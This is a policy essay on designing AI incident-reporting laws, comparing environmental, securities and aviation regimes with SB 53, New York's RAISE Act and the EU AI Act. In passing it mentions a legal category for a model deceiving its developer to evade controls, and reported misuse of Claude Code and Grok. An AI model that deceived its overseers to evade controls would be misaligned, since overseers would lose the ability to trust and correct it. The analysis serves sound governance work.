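Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. Nearly 3,500 facilities used this "Audit Policy" between 1997 and 2003, according to Toffel and Short. *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford, 2007) lists nine conditions for a full waiver of the punitive part of a fine. For example, the company must find the violation through an audit or similar programme, disclose it within 21 days and before any inspection is announced,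 and normally correct it within 60 days. If a company finds the violation some other way but meets every other condition, the punitive part is reduced by 75%.

The EPA refuses the waiver for violations that caused serious harm and for repeats of the same or a closely related violation at a facility within three years. It also makes every company repay what it saved by breaking the rule, so companies can't profit from a violation they later report.

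Stafford studied 630,832 hazardous-waste facilities and found that only 325, or about one in 1,900, disclosed their own violations in 2001. Inspectors visited just 3% of the facilities that year but detected violations at about a third of those they visited. Inspectors tend to visit likely offenders, so the rate across all facilities was lower, but violations were still far more common than disclosures.

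Facilities that inspectors visited often were more likely to disclose. State laws that gave disclosers immunity from civil penalties roughly doubled the typical facility's chance of disclosing, though only from 0.02% to 0.04%. Short and Toffel's *Coerced Confessions* (2008) likewise linked disclosure to recent enforcement and to immunity. However, a comparison of 551 companies that used the policy with 551 that regulators had caught found no sign that inspections increased its use.

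Disclosing a violation had a second benefit that the EPA had never formally promised, a lower chance of inspection the next year. Stafford estimates that a typical facility had a 1.87% chance of being inspected in 2002, or 0.04% if it had disclosed a violation the year before. Across all facilities, the average reduction was about four-fifths. Facilities with poor records gained most, because they were normally almost ten times as likely to be inspected as those with good records, and disclosure lowered both groups' chances to about the same level.

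A facility with something serious to hide could therefore benefit from confessing to something trivial. Pfaff and Sanchirico raised this possibility in *Big field, small potatoes* (2004), which compared disclosed violations with those that regulators had detected. The disclosed violations were typically minor, and more than 90% concerned reporting and record-keeping. An authority that offers lower penalties for disclosure and lets companies choose what to disclose can expect similar reports. This doesn't prove that companies were using small confessions as a distraction, since paperwork errors are also cheaper to find and the policy excludes serious harm.

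Toffel and Short investigated whether companies that disclose their own violations later improve. They matched 688 facilities that had done so with others in the same industry that had the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement over the previous two years, for a total of 19,986 facilities. After disclosure, abnormal releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from ruptured tanks, fell by 20% relative to the matched facilities, or about 0.35 fewer releases a year from an earlier average of 1.7.

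The whole improvement may have come from facilities that were already well run. Those with no recent citations had 23% fewer releases, while those with at least one had 7% fewer, a drop small enough to be chance. Inspectors seemed to distinguish between the two groups, as they inspected the first 23% less often after disclosure but did not significantly change how often they inspected the second. Stafford found the opposite, that facilities with poor records gained the most relief. The two studies covered different environmental laws and periods and used different methods, so regulators may have behaved differently in each programme.

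The published version, Toffel and Short (2011), also found that companies that disclosed improved their compliance and environmental performance. One weakness of the 2008 results is that facilities report their own toxic releases. A manager who has learned to deal with regulators more carefully might report fewer releases even if the actual number hasn't fallen.

The form of protection also seems to matter. *Self-Policing Statutes* (Guerrero and Innes, 2013) compared industries across US states from 1989 to 2003. Laws that made companies' internal audits privileged, so that opponents could not use them, tended to reduce pollution by encouraging companies to audit themselves. Sweeping immunity from penalties increased pollution, because companies had less reason to prevent it. Stafford found no clear effect of privilege on disclosure to the EPA, but the two results are compatible if privilege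 makes companies look for faults and fix them without reporting them.

For AI incidents, this evidence favours protecting a hospital's investigation over excusing the hospital for the harm. It also suggests that a voluntary reporting channel with generous protection will mostly attract careful hospitals with small faults to report.

### How Texas rewarded one particular cause

Texas tried a protection that, unlike the EPA's discount, depends on why a violation happened. When a breakdown or unplanned shutdown makes a plant release more pollution than its permit allows, and the release is above a set size, the operator must report it within 24 hours and file a final report within two weeks. Operators can avoid penalties through an "affirmative defence", which is meant for events they could not reasonably have prevented.

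Zirogiannis, Hollingsworth and Konisky (2018), in *Understanding Excess Emissions from Industrial Facilities*, trace the idea of excusing malfunctions to federal guidance from the early 1980s. The EPA let states excuse releases clearly due to unavoidable malfunctions, but not those from scheduled maintenance, start-ups and shutdowns, because operators can predict them. An operator that described a release as an accident could therefore escape a penalty it would have owed for planned work.

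The conditions look strict on paper. Under state law (*Tex. Health & Safety Code Section 382.0216*), the operator must prove the defence. Clark-Leach, Kelderman and Gibbons (2023), in *The Polluter's Playbook*, count eleven things it must show. Operators claim the defence in the emissions report itself, and the state regulator, the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, assesses the claim using its own list of questions.

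In practice the defence became routine. Clark-Leach and colleagues, who work for an environmental advocacy group, report that operators claim it by default, even for releases that obviously don't qualify. They cite an audit by a legislative oversight body, which found that the regulator granted the defence in more than 85% of cases between 2017 and 2021. The regulator itself told The Texas Tribune (2023) that only 8% of these events had led to formal enforcement since it reformed its procedures in the 2019 fiscal year.

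The pattern of reports makes it hard to believe that the success rate is high because most of the events were unavoidable. Industry reported 21,769 events in the six years to August 2022, and 20 facilities accounted for 4,394 of them. One gas plant in West Texas reported 412, about one every five days, and paid no penalties for them. More than 1,600 events lasted longer than a week.

Bad weather also plays a fairly small part in the operators' own explanations. Zirogiannis and colleagues used software to sort the words in those explanations into topics, and weather made up just over 10% of the text. Scheduled maintenance and repairs were among the five most common topics. These are shares of text, not of events, so they can't be used to work out how many claims were false. Still, the researchers concluded that excess emissions are a regular feature of industrial operations and not exceptional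 events.

Operators distorted other details too. According to The Texas Tribune, a Houston refinery burned off chemicals for a couple of hours after a power cut in 2022 but reported that the event lasted 15.5 hours. Permits limit emissions per hour, and averaging the release over two hours would have put the refinery over its limits for three pollutants.

Texas also had a safeguard against repeat offenders, but it rarely applied. An operator loses the defence if an event recurs because the operator failed to carry out an approved corrective plan. The regulator requires such a plan when it rules an event "excessive", and it did so for only 119 of the 21,769 events. The other 99.5% could recur without the operator losing the defence on this ground.

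The defence may also have affected how companies designed and described their plants. Clark-Leach and colleagues argue that some companies applied for unrealistically low emission limits, which spared them the stricter rules for major polluters, and then treated the inevitable breaches as accidents.

Federal policy has changed repeatedly. In 2015 the EPA found 36 states' rules on excess emissions inadequate and told the states to remove such defences. The EPA's *Withdrawal of Finding of Substantial Inadequacy of Implementation Plan* (2020) released Texas from that demand, but the Biden administration later objected to the Texas rules again. In 2024 a federal appeals court struck down parts of the 2015 policy but upheld the EPA's objection to defences that limit the remedies a court can order. Texas centralised its reviews in September 2022 to make them more consistent, according to TCEQ's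 *Emissions Events* (2025). That presentation, given to operators in June, still included tips on claiming the defence.

### "Unforeseeable model behaviour"

A law that excused developers when an AI model did something nobody could have predicted would probably fail for the same reasons as the Texas defence, even though it sounds fair. Every developer with a costly incident would have a reason to call the behaviour unforeseeable, and the regulator would have to disprove each claim with evidence that the developer holds. Texas had to assess about 3,600 events a year, and claims about AI would be harder to judge because engineers understand a broken valve much better than a language model.

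Whether a failure was foreseen also depends on how thoroughly the developer looked for it. Suppose one developer tests its triage software on patients with unusual heart-attack symptoms and finds that it ranks some of them too low, while a competitor never runs the test. When both products injure a patient, only the competitor can honestly call the failure unforeseen. Excusing unforeseen failures would therefore reward the ignorance that the duties to monitor and keep logs are meant to prevent. A developer could also copy the low-permit tactic by documenting its software as suitable only for typical symptoms, then calling any failure on unusual symptoms unforeseen.

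California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, partly closes off this kind of argument by barring defendants in civil suits from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants may still present evidence about foreseeability. A court is a reasonable place to decide that question because it can examine the test records and hear from the other side, whereas in an incident report the developer would be judging its own excuse.

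Drafters can test their own text for the Texas fault by changing only the stated cause in a sample report. If the reporter's protection also changes, the law gives reporters a reason to state one cause rather than another. A Texas operator that changes "pump failure" to "planned maintenance" may lose its defence. A company using the EPA's policy loses nothing by making the same change, if it found, disclosed and fixed the violation in the same way. NASA's system partly fails the test because it protects pilots only if they acted inadvertently, although the FAA judges this from its own evidence and not from the report.

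### What current AI laws and proposals protect

SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records law whatever cause the developer names, so a developer does not lose the exemption by stating the true cause. The protection is modest because it does not cover fines or lawsuits. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that SB 53 also does not require developers to report near misses. Developers can therefore withhold the events whose reports would be easiest to protect.

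India's AI governance guidelines, published in November 2025, recommend a national database of AI incidents to which organisations can report without fear of penalties. This protection also treats all causes alike, which suits a database built for learning. It is less clear what an organisation would have to include in its report to deserve the protection, or whether the regulator could still penalise the underlying harm using other evidence. A regulator also gives up little by promising not to punish reporters where reporting is voluntary. Binding rules are scarce outside the countries that build the most advanced models. Schwab and colleagues mapped AI provisions in twenty jurisdictions outside this group and found that only 22% were in binding law.

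The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, goes furthest. It would give AI developers immunity from civil suits over errors that occur when a licensed professional, such as a doctor, uses their product to serve a client. In return, developers would have to publish technical documentation and update it within 30 days of discovering a new way the product fails. The immunity would not cover reckless or deliberate misconduct.

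The 30-day condition is good because it rewards a developer for disclosing faults before they injure anyone else. But the heart-attack patient could no longer sue the developer, even if its software was the main reason for her injury. She would have to show that the hospital or its staff were at fault, and the hospital would have an incentive to blame software whose maker she could not sue.

The Frontier Model Forum wants protection for the voluntary exchange of safety information among developers and with governments, but its brief does not ask for the same protection for mandatory incident reports. The Forum argues that companies will share less if they fear penalties, lawsuits or losing ground to competitors, and that joining such an exchange should not trigger a duty to report. Its members, which include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, signed an agreement in March 2025 that lets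 recipients use shared information only for specified safety and security purposes.

Keeping the two channels apart is sensible as long as neither can replace the other. If a fault has injured someone, telling competitors about it should neither create nor remove a developer's duty to report the injury.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a summary by the think tank IAPS of a paper led by the legal scholar Noam Kolt, combines protection with a reporting duty. It proposes a safe harbour from legal liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework", along with sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting. The pairing is sound, but the quoted phrase could mean liability for what a company writes in its report, in which case the patient loses one document, or liability for the harm that the report describes, in which case she loses her claim.

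### A rule for drafters

The evidence supports protecting the act of reporting promptly and completely, and never protecting a particular cause. For an incident that injured someone, the rule has four parts:

1. The reporter earns protection by filing on time, supplying a fixed list of facts and records, and correcting errors soon after finding them. The protection is the same for every stated cause, including "not yet known".
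2. The regulator reduces its fine for the underlying fault, but not to zero, and never below what the reporter saved by allowing the fault. Injured people can still claim full damages.
3. Nobody may use the reporter's statement of cause against it in a damages suit, unless the reporter knew that the statement was false.
4. Logs, software versions, medical records and witnesses remain available to the courts, even if the reporter has also sent the same facts to the regulator.

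The first part denies protection to incomplete reports, such as one from a hospital that withholds its logs. The third part's exception comes from the rule on hospitals' device reports. The fourth has a precedent in the US Patient Safety Act of 2005, which gives legal privilege to the safety analyses that hospitals send to approved safety organisations, but not to the original medical records.

Reports of near misses can have stronger protection, including confidentiality and a full waiver of fines, because no injured person would lose access to evidence. Drafters should be careful about copying the EPA's exclusion of repeated violations, since a repeated report of the same fault may be the first sign that the developer's repair has failed. A hospital should keep its protection for reporting the fault even if the regulator fines the developer more heavily for not fixing it.

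The hardest objection to this rule is that it protects the hospital from the wrong thing, but the rule does well if the patient is certain to sue. Suppose she would receive $10 million if she won, and that a candid report would raise her chance of winning from 60% with the logs alone to 75%. Candour would then raise the hospital's expected payout from $6 million to $7.5 million, and barring the report from evidence removes that $1.5 million cost. Immunity would save the hospital the other $6 million too, all of it at the patient's expense.

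But she may never sue if she doesn't know about the software. If she has only a one-in-ten chance of finding out on her own, silence costs the hospital an average of 0.1 × 0.6 × $10 million = $0.6 million. If an honest report leads to an investigation that alerts her, the hospital expects to pay $6 million, which is $5.4 million more. Barring the report from evidence doesn't remove that difference, because the hospital fears the lawsuit itself rather than the report's use in court. Keeping the whole matter confidential would solve the hospital's problem, but only by keeping her from learning that she has a claim.

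The solution is for the injured patient to be alerted by something other than the report. A law could require hospitals to tell every patient whose case the software ranked, whether or not anything went wrong, and to give patients their own logs on request. If half of injured patients then sued, the hospital would expect to pay 0.5 × 0.6 × $10 million = $3 million whether it reported or not, so it would save nothing by keeping quiet. Hospitals would face more lawsuits, some of them unfounded, and would probably oppose the requirement for that reason.

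This kind of notice works for a patient with a medical record, but it works badly when an AI system does a little harm to many people whom nobody can identify, such as job applicants whom a faulty screening tool never showed to an employer. In those cases an honest report will still leave the reporter worse off than silence would, and the legislature has to offset this with better detection and a heavier penalty for not reporting.

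## Setting the threshold above which a report is due

A penalty for not reporting applies only to events above the threshold. A hospital that wants to stay silent may therefore not need to break the law, because it can decide that an event fell below the threshold. Nobody will question that decision unless somebody else examines the event.

Thresholds come in four kinds, which differ mainly in who can judge whether they have been met. Some laws require a report once harm has happened, such as a death or serious injury. Outsiders can often check this, but the report comes too late for the person harmed. Other laws require a report when harm was possible, which often only the developer can judge, because nobody else knows what the system nearly did. A third kind is a number, such as pounds of a chemical or hours of lost service, which anyone with the records can apply. The fourth is importance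 to a reader, as in the materiality test of securities law. The company has to judge what an investor would consider important, and a court may disagree years later.

The triage patient's heart damage would meet most harm thresholds. If a second nurse had moved her to the front of the queue in time to prevent the damage, only a risk threshold would have covered the event. A threshold of ten injured patients would exclude her case unless somebody added up cases from several hospitals. One injury would also rarely meet a threshold based on what matters to the developer's shareholders.

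### When denying the cause removes the duty

Many thresholds also contain a causal test. A law that requires a report "when an AI system causes serious harm" applies only if serious harm occurred and the AI caused it. The hospital can't easily deny the heart damage, but it can conclude that the nurse caused the delay, and then it has nothing to file. The regulator wants the report in order to learn the cause, but gets one only if the hospital has already concluded that the AI was the cause.

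A causal trigger makes lying safer, because a hospital that wrongly blames the nurse files no report and so leaves no false statement for an inspector to check. Deterring that lie takes the $90 million penalty for silence from the earlier example, rather than the $23 million penalty for stating a false cause. Even the larger penalty may fail, because the hospital can say that it considered the question in good faith and decided that no report was due.

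The missing reports also make the remaining ones harder to interpret. Suppose forty hospitals use the software and each has one dangerous delay. The software contributed to thirty of the delays, but only ten hospitals admit it. Under a causal trigger, the regulator receives ten reports and could easily mistake them for isolated faults. If a report is due whenever the software was running and a patient waited longer than a set limit, the regulator receives forty reports and can compare them, whatever cause each hospital gives.

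The second rule uses a fact trigger. So does the US crash order, under which the duty to report depends on whether the automated driving system was on within 30 seconds of the crash. Drafters who keep a causal test can at least weaken it, for example by requiring a report when AI "may have contributed". The test for the Texas fault also works here. If changing only the cause in a sample event removes the duty to report, the law rewards organisations for denying that cause.

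### Importance to an investor

The modern test of materiality comes from *TSC Industries v. Northway*, a 1976 US Supreme Court case about what shareholders should have been told before voting on a takeover. An omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important, meaning that it would have significantly altered the "total mix" of available information. A lower court had asked only whether a shareholder *might* consider the fact important. The Supreme Court rejected that test because managers who feared liability might "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information".

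The TSC test is hard to apply to something that may never happen. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a company that was negotiating a merger had publicly denied it three times. The Supreme Court held that the importance of an uncertain event depends on its probability and magnitude together.

Suppose that the triage developer is a listed company worth $2 billion. It learns of the wrong ranking and thinks there is a 5% chance that the fault will force it to withdraw the product, at a cost of $600 million. In millions of dollars, the expected loss is

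$$0.05 \times 600 = 30$$

which is 1.5% of the company's value. If three more hospitals then report the same fault and the chance rises to 30%, the expected loss becomes $180 million, or 9%. The Court set no percentage, but a loss of 9% is much harder to call unimportant than one of 1.5%. The software is no worse than it was before. The developer simply knows more about it, so a developer that never asks the other hospitals can sincerely keep its estimate at 5%.

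The Supreme Court has also declined to replace this judgement with a fixed rule. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), a drug company had received reports that people lost their sense of smell after using its cold remedy. The Court unanimously rejected the company's argument that the reports were immaterial because there were too few to be statistically significant. A few incident reports can therefore be material, particularly when they concern a company's main product, but a company cannot always tell in advance which ones a court will consider important.

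### A deadline that starts with a decision

In July 2023 the SEC added a short deadline to this test for cyber-attacks. US-listed companies use Form 8-K to announce important events between their regular reports. As adopted, Item 1.05 of that form gave a company four business days to describe a material cyber incident and its likely effects. The four days began when the company decided the incident was material, not when it discovered it. The company had to decide "without unreasonable delay", but one that investigated for six weeks before deciding could still file on time.

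In January 2024 Microsoft and Hewlett Packard Enterprise both reported under Item 1.05 that hackers linked to the Russian state had got into staff email, although neither company had concluded that the intrusion was material. They may have filed to be safe, since the risk of an enforcement case for not reporting is worse than the slight embarrassment of reporting unnecessarily.

In May 2024 Erik Gerding, who then ran the SEC division that reviews company filings, asked companies to keep Item 1.05 for incidents they had found to be material. He suggested reporting other incidents under Item 8.01, which covers any other event a company wants to announce, because he was concerned that investors would mistake minor incidents for serious ones. Companies then shifted their voluntary notices towards Item 8.01, which has no deadline and no required contents.

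The guidance made Item 1.05 easier to interpret, because a filing there now meant that the company considered the incident material. It also gave companies an acceptable way to disclose an incident without calling it material, so a fall in Item 1.05 filings after May 2024 cannot show that attacks became less serious. In May 2025 five banking associations petitioned the SEC to rescind the disclosure rule, arguing among other things that early public disclosure can help attackers. That objection is weaker for AI incident reports sent confidentially to a regulator.

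### What silence can mean

A company that reports nothing may have chosen to stay silent or may have had nothing above the threshold to report. Heitzman, Wasley and Zimmerman (2010) examined this problem using advertising spending, which US companies had to disclose only if it was material. Companies that disclosed their spending may have done so by choice or because they had to, so researchers who treat every disclosure as voluntary can misread companies' motives.

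Some companies stay silent to hide an incident, though. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, compared attacks that companies disclosed with attacks they withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share values fell by about 0.7% in the month a company disclosed an attack, and by about 3.6% in the month outsiders revealed a withheld one. The researchers conclude that managers tended to withhold the more severe attacks. They estimate that managers disclosed an attack only when investors already put the chance that one had happened at about 40%.

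The gap between 0.7% and 3.6% probably overstates how much worse the withheld attacks were. Outsiders are more likely to discover large attacks than small ones, and part of the 3.6% fall may be investors' reaction to the concealment. But a fall of that size still suggests that investors would have considered many of the withheld attacks important, so it was often wrong to classify them as below the threshold.

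A regulator can learn more from an absence of incident reports by requiring organisations to file regular returns even when they have nothing to report. A developer might have to state each quarter how many events it assessed, how many it judged not to be reportable, and why. If it later turns out that the developer knew about the triage fault and left it out of the return, the regulator can punish it for a false statement rather than having to work out why no report was filed.

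### Counting pounds of chemicals

Numerical thresholds remove most of this judgement. The US Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986, requires industrial sites to report their releases of listed chemicals. A site with at least ten full-time employees generally has to report on a chemical if it manufactures or processes more than 25,000 pounds of it in a year, or uses more than 10,000 pounds in other ways. The threshold depends on how much of the chemical the site handles, not how much escapes, so a site cannot avoid reporting by calling a leak small or blaming a contractor for it.

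The right threshold depends on how dangerous the thing being reported is. For the 2001 reporting year, the EPA lowered the threshold for most uses of lead to 100 pounds, because lead persists in the environment and builds up in living things. Thousands of sites had to report lead for the first time, so a chart of reported lead releases that was not adjusted for the change would show a sudden increase in pollution that did not happen.

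The same error can make pollution appear to fall. Suppose a site uses 10,100 pounds of a solvent and releases 2,000 pounds of it, then the next year uses 9,900 pounds and releases 1,960. Its use is now below the threshold, so it no longer has to report, and the public record shows releases falling by 2,000 pounds when they fell by 40. *What Do We Really Know?* (Bennear 2008) estimated that such disappearances could account for as much as 40% of the apparent decline in toxic releases in Massachusetts. Some sites may have cut their use to avoid the paperwork and others may have fallen below the threshold by chance, but the public record doesn't distinguish between them.

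AI laws that base the threshold on affected users or financial losses will have the same problem. A developer could also split the effects of one fault across several products or countries so that each part falls below the threshold. It helps to require reporters to combine events with the same root cause, and to require anyone who drops below the threshold to file for one more year.

### The AI thresholds now in law

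California's SB 53 applies to developers of "frontier models", which are general models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, so it probably wouldn't cover the triage developer. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies all four. According to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026 and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

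The European Union's AI Act imposes two incident-reporting duties. One covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medical triage, and the other covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to start in August 2026. The law firm Cuatrecasas gives the new dates in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and another firm, Pinsent Masons, lists incident reporting among the postponed duties. The duty on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. Schwab and colleagues describe South Korea's voluntary guidelines for financial companies.

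| Rule | What makes a report due | Link to AI | Deadline | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | (1) Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or injury; (2) harm from a catastrophic risk; (3) loss of control of a model, causing death or injury; (4) a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | "Results in", "causing" or "materially contribute" for the first three | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since 1 January 2026 |
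| New York, RAISE Act | The same four kinds | The same | 72 hours from deciding that an incident occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did; 24 hours as in California | From 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | The system "directly or indirectly" led to it | Once the provider establishes a causal link or its reasonable likelihood, and within 15 days of awareness; 10 days for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products |
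| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident, as defined above | The same | "Without undue delay" | Since 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| South Korea, financial guidelines | An AI incident that risks becoming systemic has occurred or may occur | A concern is enough | Immediately | 2026, voluntary |

California's first three kinds of critical safety incident all require harm, so a developer whose model weights are stolen has no duty to report the theft as one until somebody is injured or dies, or a catastrophic risk materialises. By then, the authorities may have lost their best chance to find the thief. Only the fourth kind can cover a near miss. It is also the hardest for an outsider to judge, because the developer must decide whether its own model was deceptive and whether the episode showed that catastrophic risk had "materially increased".

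The second kind depends on several judgements about cause. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", and the model must "materially contribute" to the mass casualties or damage in a single incident. The law excludes harm that a model caused in combination with other software if the model did not contribute materially. A developer that decides its model did not contribute materially does not have to file a report or explain that decision. AGORA's text also requires California's reporting form to ask why an incident qualifies, but only developers that have already accepted that their incident qualifies will have to answer.

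Both state laws let members of the public report incidents, which gives the authorities another way to hear about a dubious exclusion. But the agencies must review developers' reports and only "may" review the public's.

New York's deadline is better than California's, mainly because of when it starts. California's 15 days run from "discovering the critical safety incident", so a developer could argue that it had discovered only an odd event and the clock hadn't started. Item 1.05 has the same weakness. New York's 72 hours can start either when the developer decides that an incident has occurred or when it has facts that would support a reasonable belief that one has, so delaying the decision doesn't necessarily delay the report. The New York State Senate's text also allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. It expressly preserves a large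 developer's right to assert that someone or something else was responsible for the harm. That right is fair in court, but it would be better if a developer that intended to blame someone else still had to report the event.

The words "directly or indirectly" make the EU's reporting threshold for high-risk AI much easier to meet. If the triage software ranks a patient too low and a nurse accepts the ranking, the software has arguably led indirectly to the patient's injury, so naming the nurse as the cause should not remove the duty to report. The Act lists emergency triage among its high-risk uses, although providers of software that counts as a medical device would mostly report injuries under the EU's device rules instead. The provider still has to establish a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, but the outer limits of 2, 10 and 15 days run from when it becomes aware of the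 incident. A provider that never finds any likelihood of a link can argue that the duty never arose.

DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many terms in its definition vague or undefined, which industry has criticised. The Act also defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI *system*, but the reporting duty for general-purpose models falls on the provider of the underlying *model*. That provider could therefore claim that the fault lay in another company's product. Bastians and Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (2026) argues that the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

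The general-purpose duty also sets no fixed number of days. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models does, and it defines a near miss. Schwab and colleagues explain that a provider following the code has to act on a near miss only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the event materially undermined its case for the model's safety. The provider therefore judges its own safety case.

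Korea's guidelines call for a report even if no harm has occurred and no cause has been established, and they don't let the reporter dismiss a concern as immaterial. They carry no penalty and cover only financial companies, so we can't tell from them what such a low threshold would produce if it were compulsory. None of the twenty jurisdictions in Schwab and colleagues' sample, which includes the EU, has a binding duty to report near misses.

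Several countries have avoided writing an AI threshold by using an existing reporting channel, such as the one for data breaches. This saves time, but the channel's old trigger still determines which incidents must be reported. If a hospital's triage software ranks a patient too low without leaking her data or crashing the hospital's computers, a data-breach or outage rule may not require a report, however badly she is hurt. A drafter can keep the channel and change the trigger. India has done this in part by adding AI-assisted attacks to the events that organisations must report to its cyber-security agency within six hours.

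### Ten incidents and an eight-step test

Few people have checked whether thresholds like these catch the incidents that matter. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) wrote eight criteria based on AI laws and on rules from health, finance and nuclear safety, then applied them to ten documented cases. They wanted to identify incidents that need an international response, which is a higher bar than a company's duty to report, but they designed the criteria to avoid weaknesses they saw in existing laws.

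Five cases led to full escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear AI role, such as a Chinese-linked group's use of Anthropic's Claude Code for cyber-espionage. One of the alerts was for an exposed database of 1.5 million access tokens, which caused little known harm but could have caused a great deal.

The first criterion is whether AI was a causal factor, so a case can be discarded at the first step. The researchers discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, and the accused already knew some toxicology. That may have been correct, but it shows how this criterion excludes cases where AI's role is not yet known, as if AI had been ruled out. The criteria do allow for different levels of confidence about the cause, which should help as long as low confidence leads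 to further investigation rather than a discard.

Two of the escalated cases involved many small harms. Users of the Grok chatbot generated about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at the peak, and OpenAI disclosed that roughly 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Most of these interactions would fall below a severity threshold if judged one at a time. Gomez and colleagues escalated both cases by grouping interactions with a shared cause. Neither California's SB 53 nor the EU Act includes a similar grouping step, but European financial regulation does. It also sets intermediate numerical thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or 24 hours of disruption, whereas California's start at 50 casualties or a billion dollars.

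The results have serious limitations. The researchers chose the cases, wrote the criteria and judged the outcomes, so a different team might have sorted the ten cases differently. They report that the image and mental-health cases never reached the severity level for escalation in any single category of harm, but also that severity triggered escalation once they had grouped the interactions. These two findings are hard to reconcile without some generous scoring. The test also used public accounts, but in practice a company with a stake in the outcome would answer the first question itself. A study of how real companies apply the causal gate would be more informative, and would probably show more discarded cases.

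For harms that never stop, the researchers propose monitoring the rate and requiring a report when it changes abnormally. Suppose a busy hospital sees 10,000 emergency patients a month and staff normally correct 20 of the software's rankings. A report could be due in any month with 30 or more corrections. The hospital could apply this rule without deciding what caused the corrections, and the rule would reveal a bad software update quickly. If corrections occur at random, a normal month has about a 2% chance of reaching 30, so forty such hospitals would produce nearly one false alarm a month. An investigator could handle that number, but a threshold of 25 would produce about six. The regulator also has to set the normal rate, because a developer could set its own too high.

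### A short notice and a full report

Low thresholds catch warnings that higher ones miss, but they can overwhelm the people who write and read the reports. The forty hospitals in this example correct about 9,600 rankings a year. If every correction required a full report taking 20 hours, the reports would take 192,000 hours a year, the work of more than a hundred full-time staff. The hospitals would soon start copying old reports, as companies do with their risk warnings. The Supreme Court's worry about an avalanche of trivial information applies to regulators as much as to shareholders. Sidhu and colleagues describe a similar burden inside AI companies, where staff must sort through growing numbers of automated alerts.

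A high threshold avoids the flood of reports but loses most of the evidence. If 96 of the 9,600 corrections came too late to prevent injury, a harm threshold would produce 96 reports, and the regulator would never learn about the other 9,504. Those include the near misses, which hospitals have the least reason to misdescribe.

The usual answer is two thresholds, a low one for a short notice and a high one for a full report. If a notice takes six minutes and a full report takes 20 hours, 9,600 notices take 960 hours and 96 full reports take 1,920. The total is 2,880 hours, or 1.5% of the time that 9,600 full reports would need.

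Broadly, US aviation rules require an aircraft operator to notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately of any accident and of certain listed incidents, such as a failure of the flight controls. The operator must file a written report within ten days of an accident. For a listed incident, it owes a written report only if the board asks for one, so the board rather than the operator decides which of these incidents deserve more attention.

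Other regimes have two reporting stages but only one threshold. The EU AI Act lets a provider file an incomplete first report and complete it later, and SB 53 lets a developer amend its report. These provisions help honest reporters who don't yet know the cause, but an event below the threshold still leaves no record.

For AI incidents, the two tiers could work as follows:

1. A notice is due whenever recorded facts show a specified event, for example that the software was running and a patient's urgency was later raised by two levels. It gives the time, the software version and what happened, and does not ask for the cause.
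2. A full report, including the cause, is due when the event involves death or serious injury, whether or not the reporter thinks AI was responsible.
3. The regulator can require a full report on any notice, and should normally do so when several notices share a software version or a type of error.

Under these rules, blaming the nurse doesn't change a hospital's duty to report. The hospital could still understate an injury to avoid the full report, but the notice would already be on file, so an investigator would know which patient's records to check.

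If staff must file a notice every time they correct a ranking, a tired nurse has a reason to leave a doubtful one alone, and the rule would make patients less safe. The hospital's computers should therefore generate the notice from the logs, so that the person who made the correction has no extra work. An event that staff have little reason to avoid, such as a patient's later diagnosis, would be an even better trigger for the notice.

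Once published, the totals could also be misused. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) warns, as Abraham and colleagues do, against reading raw counts as rates of harm. A hospital with 400 notices may just have more patients than one with 40, or nurses who are more alert. If journalists ranked hospitals by the total, the careful ones would look worst and learn to report less. Regulators should publish rates per patient and say clearly when a threshold has changed, so that nobody takes a rise caused by the new rule as a sign of new danger.

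The Frontier Model Forum is concerned that broad mandatory triggers could discourage voluntary sharing. That concern applies to this design too, and there is no good evidence yet on how large the effect would be. It should be smaller when the compulsory notice contains only facts the organisation already records, because engineers would still have their own explanations to share voluntarily. A developer that objects even to disclosing the time and software version of a failure probably doesn't want the regulator to know about the failure at all.

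## Wording the form so that facts come before causes

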